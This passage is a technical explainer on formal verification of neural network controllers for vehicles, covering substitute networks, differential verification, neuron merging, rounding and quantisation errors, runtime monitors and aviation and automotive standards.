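Whole-drive calibration also covers only drives of the recorded length. If each corner has its own 95% guarantee, the union bound gives 80% for a lap with four corners and 0% for a lap with twenty. A team that wants 95% for a whole lap has to record whole laps.

A change in the images before calibration does not invalidate the error bounds. The camera network in the Mountain Car test had learned from images with different levels of contrast but no blur. The team then blurred the images in all the recorded runs, so the error bounds account for blur. If the team had recorded only sharp images and the blur had come later, the 95% figure would no longer have applied. Similarly, TaxiNet's errors on bright images would not give a valid bound for a dark taxiway, however many bright images a team collected.

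## What a proof says about the deployed vehicle

A closed-loop proof is about a model made up of the network's weights, equations for the car, and formulas or statistics for the sensors. It applies to a real vehicle only as far as the vehicle matches the model. Even the network in the model may differ from the deployed one. If Verisig cannot accept the deployed network, you could instead verify a small, smooth network that behaves almost the same way, as Ivanov and colleagues suggested in 2018 with sigmoid networks.

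### How a proof carries over

Call the deployed network h and the substitute s. Suppose their commands never differ by more than ε, so that

|h(y) − s(y)| ≤ ε for every measurement y that can occur.

The deployed network's command is then s(y) + d, where d lies between −ε and ε. If a verifier proves that the loop with s is safe for every such disturbance d, the loop with h is safe too.

The toy car's contract worked the same way. A perception error of up to 10 cm changed the command by up to 5 cm, and a car within 10 cm of the centre line stayed within 10 cm of it. With ε = 6 cm, the bound on the car's next distance from the line is 11 cm, so the proof fails.

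The measurements that can occur depend on h, but the verifier can avoid circular reasoning by working one step at a time. It starts with the initial set of states, finds the measurements possible there, checks that the two networks agree to within ε on them, and computes the next set with the disturbance included. That set contains every state the real loop can be in at the next step, so the same argument applies to the following step.

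How small ε must be depends on the plant. At 2.4 metres per second, one extra degree of steering turns the F1/10 car by about 5 degrees per second. If this error goes uncorrected, the car is 11 cm off its line after one second. The controller corrects such errors, but the verifier must allow for a new one at each of the seventy steering decisions.

### Bounding the difference

Testing the two networks on a grid of measurements does not work for the racing car, because its controller takes 21 laser distances. Dividing each ray's range into ten half-metre intervals gives 10²¹ combinations, and checking a billion per second would take about 32,000 years. Even then, you would have tested only one scan from each combination.

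Most of those scans are impossible in any hallway. A grid over the car's two position coordinates and its heading, with 100 divisions for each, has only a million cells. This grid relies on the LiDAR formulas, so it excludes scans with reflected rays, and cameras have no such formulas. Bounding the difference across a whole cell would also require a verifier that accepts the original network.

Open-loop verifiers accept many convolutional networks, so you could combine the two networks into one that outputs their difference and try to prove that it stays within ε. This is hard when the verifier bounds each network separately. If both outputs lie between 0 and 3, those bounds only show that the difference is between −3 and 3, even if the networks are identical. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that two leading verifiers of the time struggled to prove that identical networks were the same.

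*ReluDiff* instead follows the difference between corresponding neurons through the layers. If one network multiplies an input y by w and the other multiplies its input y′ by w′, then

w′y′ − wy = w′(y′ − y) + (w′ − w)y.

When the same input between 0 and 1 is multiplied by weights of 2 and 2.01, bounding the difference between the products directly gives at most 0.01. Bounding the two products separately would allow a difference of up to 2.01. Applying a ReLU to two values always leaves their difference between zero and its previous value, so the difference never grows.

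*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) improves these bounds for structurally similar ReLU networks, such as a network and its compressed version. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) adds a check that two networks always choose the same class. A controller that picks from a list of commands, like the quadrotor's, needs this check because a tiny difference in the scores can change the command completely. All three methods are a poor fit for the substitution that Ivanov and colleagues had in mind, because a fully connected tanh network has no neurons that correspond to those of a convolutional ReLU network.

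Replacing the activation functions one by one would preserve the correspondence. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, prove an error bound for this kind of replacement, although in the opposite direction. They turn smooth activation functions into straight pieces so that tools for ReLU networks can handle them. If a neuron's incoming values have errors, its output error is at most

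(steepest slope of the activation function) × (sum of |weight| × incoming error) + (error of the replacement).

Applying this layer by layer gives a worst-case error for the whole network, equal to a weighted sum of the replacement errors. The weights show where extra pieces help most, so the team used them to distribute a fixed number of pieces over the neurons. In tests on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, whose activation functions each have their own learned shape, this gave consistently narrower output ranges than when every neuron got the same number of pieces.

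Schwartz and colleagues warn that their calculated worst-case error may be much larger than the true maximum. Suppose a neuron adds one value with weight 3 and subtracts another with weight 3, and both values are 0.01 too high. The errors cancel, but the formula adds their absolute values and gives 0.06. The team also measured each replacement error at only 1,000 grid points. They derived a correction for the gaps between points but did not implement it, because the correction was negligible in the cases they checked by hand. The published ranges are therefore not strictly proven.

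The same formula works for replacing ReLU with a smooth function, and it can be used without a verifier for the original network. For example, the Swish function zσ(kz) approaches ReLU as k grows and differs from it by at most 0.28/k, or 0.0028 for k = 100. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 10, this bound grows about tenfold per layer and reaches about 31 after five layers.

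A larger k reduces this error but makes the bend at zero sharper. For k = 100, the second derivative at zero is 50. On inputs from −0.5 to 0.5, Taylor's theorem allows an error of up to 6.25 for a first-order expansion, while the straight-line enclosure of ReLU has an error of up to 0.125. So a smooth function close enough to ReLU to be a good substitute loses the expected advantage of smoothness.

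### Substitutes for image controllers

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, tried substitution on convolutional networks that controlled a pendulum, Mountain Car and CartPole from camera images. For each, they trained small networks to give the same commands from the state alone and to be insensitive to small changes in the state, which makes verification easier. They verified the small networks with POLAR and enlarged the results to allow for the difference from the original controllers.

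They considered the true maximum difference impractical to obtain, so they used a statistical bound. They divided the starting states into regions, simulated 60 runs from each and recorded the largest difference in each run. For a 95% guarantee, the bound is the third largest of the 60 values. They tried this with the difference between the commands, which is the argument with ε, and with the distance between the trajectories. The table gives the share of the safe starting states that each method managed to approve, where simulations determined which were safe:

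| Method | Pendulum | Mountain Car | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on the original controller, no substitute | 65.6% | 46.9% | 67.0% |
| One substitute, difference in commands | 6.0% | 10.5% | 65.5% |
| Several substitutes, difference in commands | 40.5% | 26.6% | 72.4% |
| Several substitutes, distance between trajectories | 79.4% | 72.1% | 74.5% |

On two of the three systems, bounding the commands worked worse than having no substitute. At every step of a run, the verifier has to allow for the largest difference seen anywhere in that run. Comparing trajectories worked better, but it requires simulations of the original closed loop, which already show much of what you want to know.

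The guarantee is also weaker than the paper's theorem suggests. The theorem gives a 95% probability that the enlarged set contains the trajectories from all starts in a region, but the statistics support that probability only for a single start drawn at random. If the substitute fails badly on 3% of the starts, the bound reflects this only when at least three of the 60 sampled runs are bad, which happens about 27% of the time. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification.

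An exact substitute avoids the problem of ε. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) systematically converts controllers with discrete commands into equivalent soft decision trees, without training. This makes ε zero, so a proof about the tree applies directly to the network.

Newer tools have also removed much of the reason for substitution. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds networks with ReLU or smooth activation functions and passes the resulting formulas straight to the plant analysis. Proving ε would require bounding the original network anyway, so it makes more sense to use those bounds directly in the loop.

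### Merging neurons

Another way to simplify a network is to remove neurons whose outputs hardly vary over the inputs being considered. A sigmoid neuron, for example, outputs nearly 1 for any large input. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) remove such neurons and prove bounds on the resulting error.

Suppose three such neurons have outputs between 0.98 and 1 for every permitted input, and the next neuron multiplies them by 2, −1 and 0.5. Their combined contribution lies between 1.45 and 1.52. The method deletes the three neurons and adds this interval to the next neuron's offset. The reduced network's outputs include all those of the original, so a safety proof for the reduced network also holds for the original. The method works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately.

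In handwritten-digit networks with two to six layers of 256 neurons, only 5% to 15% of the neurons remained on average, and CORA could still verify all the test images. In another test, with six layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, a tolerance of 0.005 left 42% of the neurons, and every image was verified. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 left 24% of the neurons but reduced the share of verified images to 69%.

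Convolutional networks are well suited to merging because neighbouring pixels often have similar colours. In a small photograph of a truck, the method sorted all 3,072 input values into 21 groups. Merging addresses the size problem that kept convolutional layers out of Verisig, but the remaining neurons keep their activation functions, so a ReLU network is still not smooth.

The reduction is valid only for the input set used to compute it. A moving camera produces a new input set at every step, so each step would normally need a new reduction. Ladner and Althoff suggest that a reduction could be reused once a system settles. In the competition's quadrotor problem, the drone barely moves during the last second. You could slightly enlarge the set of states at four seconds, reduce the network for that set, and reuse the reduced network for as long as the drone's state stays inside the enlarged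 set.

### Deploying the network you verified

The simplest way to make a proof apply to the deployed network is to deploy the network you verified. The racing-car team did this with its tanh controllers. For networks that take images as input, the question is how much performance you lose by using only smooth, fully connected networks.

*Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that removes or shrinks a network's layers and trains the smaller network to imitate the original. One test case was DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images and has five convolutional layers. The verifier Neurify ran for more than five hours on each property of the original network without reaching an answer.

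| Version of DAVE-2 | Neurons | Mean squared difference from the original | Average time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82,669 | – | 20,000 seconds, undecided |
| Two convolutional layers kept | 74,045 | 0.008 | 5,000 seconds |
| No convolutional layers | 161 | 0.062 | 30 seconds |

A verifier for fully connected networks proved all ten properties of a version of the original network without convolutional layers, taking less than a minute for each. Each property required the steering angle to stay within 10 degrees of the recorded one for slightly altered versions of one image. Proofs for ten images did not mean that this version drove like the original. The mean squared difference between the two networks' steering angles is nearly eight times the original's mean squared error of 0.008 against the recorded angles. If the angles are in radians, the two networks typically differ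 by about 14 degrees, which is close to the F1/10 car's maximum steering angle.

The loss was smaller for DroNet, a residual network that gives a drone a steering angle and a collision warning. The mean squared difference between the simplified and original networks' steering angles was 0.020, about the same as the original's error, and the two agreed on 97.9% of the collision warnings. A verifier could now prove or disprove all 20 properties, but 12 were false.

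These numbers come from recorded images, so they do not measure how well the simplified networks drive. A fully connected network with more than 161 neurons might imitate DAVE-2 better. The simplified networks in these tests kept ReLU, so the results do not show how much changing the activation function would reduce performance.

Depth probably accounts for much of that disadvantage in sigmoid networks. Training sends corrections backwards through the layers and multiplies them by each activation function's slope. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so ten layers can shrink a correction by a factor of a million unless large weights compensate. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero but also flattens out for large inputs. This shrinking matters little in the racing car's network, which has two hidden layers, but much more in a network with fifty. SiLU and GELU are smooth and avoid this problem, but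 Verisig has no error bounds for them.

### The other conditions

Even when the deployed network is exactly the verified one, the proof depends on several other conditions. The racing car shows what they involve:

| Condition | What the proof assumes | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | A bicycle model with constant throttle and no slip angle | The team found the loss of accuracy slight at low speed, but there is no proved bound |
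| Timing | The network answers instantly, ten times a second | In the 2026 competition, updating the command continuously reversed the result for a pendulum |
| Sensor | Every laser ray follows one of four formulas | A controller with a finished proof crashed in all ten runs in a hallway with reflective surfaces |
| Initial set | The car starts in a 20 cm strip | In the Mountain Car problem, the start at −0.6 fell short of the required score |
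| Time horizon | Seven seconds | The track runs also stopped after seven seconds |
| Arithmetic | Real numbers with unlimited precision | Rounding can break properties that hold for real numbers |

You can sometimes treat a mismatch between the plant model and the real vehicle as another disturbance. If a misaligned wheel changes the steering angle by at most half a degree and the substitute network's output differs from the original's by at most one degree, the verifier can allow for a total error of 1.5 degrees. This requires an upper limit on each error, not just an average from tests.

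Initial sets are often narrower than they look. In the quadrotor proof by Ivanov and colleagues, the drone could start up to 5 cm from its planned position in two horizontal directions, but its height and all three velocities had to match the plan exactly. The proof therefore doesn't cover a drone that a gust has already set moving. Finding that part of an initial set fails can help with training. The team thought the Mountain Car network did badly near −0.6 because few training runs had started there, and suggested adding more.

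A proof that covers a limited time holds forever if the system always ends that period inside the set of states it started from. In the toy loop, the car ends each step inside its starting set, so a one-step proof is enough. Nobody has shown the same for the racing car and its corner.

### Rounding and quantised weights

Computers store most numbers in neural networks with a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million again, because the numbers it can store near that size are 8 apart. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and different software may get slightly different outputs from the same network.

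*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), an activation function that resembles the sigmoid. SoftSign never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger input. A proof that assumes it never decreases would therefore be wrong for the code that runs. According to the paper, rounding differences in neural networks can be large enough to invalidate many of the proofs verifiers produce.

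For a small controller, you can bound the rounding error by hand. If each neuron sums at most 64 terms whose absolute values total at most 10, rounding to 32 bits changes the sum by at most about 0.00004. If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron also total at most 10, the error grows roughly tenfold per layer. In a network with two hidden tanh layers and a steering range of ±15 degrees, the command changes by less than a tenth of a degree. The verifier can add this error to the other disturbances. In a deep network, the error bound soon grows too large to be useful.

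The alternative is to verify the program code itself, with tools that follow every rounding step. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the problems, a wrong verdict for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. Supplying explicit code for functions the tools did not fully support, such as tanh, hardly helped.

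Quantisation makes the problem larger. Many deployed networks store each weight with 8 bits or fewer to save memory and time. Rounding to 8 bits divides the range of weights into 256 steps, so each weight changes by up to half a step, or 0.2% of the range.

The ModelStar method in NNV3 verifies a network for all weights within such a range. Tumlin and colleagues tested it on a fully connected network for handwritten digits, changing the weights of one layer at a time. For changes of up to 0.2% in one of the layers, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images would still be classified correctly, compared with 13 for an earlier method. It left the other 31 undecided. Changing several layers, or a very wide one, makes the computation much slower.

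This is useful if you want one proof to cover several ways of rounding. If you already have the quantised weights, you can verify that network directly, because the weights are fixed numbers. The arithmetic is harder, and ModelStar does not model the fixed-point calculations that quantised networks often use. If the hardware also rounds each neuron's output to 8 bits, a smooth tanh curve becomes a staircase with 256 steps, which has no derivative at the jumps.

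A verifier can treat the staircase as a smooth curve with an error of up to half a step. For outputs between −1 and 1, this error is at most about 0.004 per neuron. With the same weights as in the rounding example, the steering command could be off by about 6.5 degrees, almost half the maximum angle. The real error would usually be much smaller because the individual errors partly cancel, but a safety proof has to cover the worst case.

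### Checking the conditions while driving

A runtime monitor is a program that checks these conditions while the vehicle is moving. For the racing car's plant model, it would predict the next position and heading from the current ones and the steering command, then compare the prediction with the measurement a tenth of a second later. If the difference exceeds the proof's limit, the proof no longer applies to that drive. ModelPlex, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University, derives such checks from a verified model and proves that the safety result holds as long as the checks pass.

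The car's LiDAR also suits monitoring because its 21 readings contain far more information than is needed to locate the car. If five rays bounce away, the monitor can search for a position and heading that match the other sixteen readings and detect that the five do not fit. It could still miss a fault near a corner if the false long readings happen to match a slightly different position.

Detecting a fault keeps the car safe only if a safe response follows, such as braking. That response needs its own proof, starting from wherever the car might be when the alarm comes. At 2.4 metres per second, the car moves 24 cm between readings. If the monitor waits for two bad scans in a row to avoid false alarms, the car travels nearly half a metre, which is more than the 30 cm clearance in the proof. In the hallway with reflective surfaces, a strict monitor might stop the car so often that it never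 gets around the corner.

For substitution, a monitor could do more than raise an alarm. The vehicle could run both networks on every measurement and limit the deployed network's command to within ε of the substitute's:

- if h(y) is within ε of s(y), the vehicle uses h(y)
- if h(y) is larger than s(y) + ε, it uses s(y) + ε
- if h(y) is smaller than s(y) − ε, it uses s(y) − ε

The limit keeps the command within ε of the substitute's, so nobody has to prove anything about the deployed network, which could be a transformer of any size. The proof still depends on the plant and sensor models, and the substitute has to drive well enough to keep the car safe. If the two networks' commands often differ by more than ε, the limit also removes much of the benefit of the larger network.

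Cameras are harder to monitor because no formula gives the correct image. A program can measure how much an image differs from the training images, but a familiar-looking image can still lead to a wrong estimate. A second sensor, such as a LiDAR that measures the distance to the same lane edge, gives a better check as long as the two sensors don't fail under the same conditions.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

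EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the trained model is stable when its inputs change slightly, and monitor whether the inputs stay within those conditions. Formal methods can provide some of this evidence, but EASA does not require them. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory text for AI in aviation.

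ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and the aircraft systems manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examined the role of formal methods. Its example was a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing from sensor data. The report considered properties such as stability under small input changes and whether the estimate moves in the right direction as signs of wear increase. These open-loop properties are better suited to a network that advises on maintenance than to one that steers.

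SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards, have been preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. It focuses on models that are trained before deployment and do not change in service, a condition that a proof about fixed weights also requires.

For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera's poor view in fog. Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers have to argue, with evidence, that the AI components are safe enough for their purpose.

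Neither EASA's concept paper nor ISO/PAS 8800 requires a closed-loop proof. A manufacturer could use one to support the claim that a controller is safe under stated conditions, but would need track tests, sensor data and monitoring to show that the vehicle meets those conditions.
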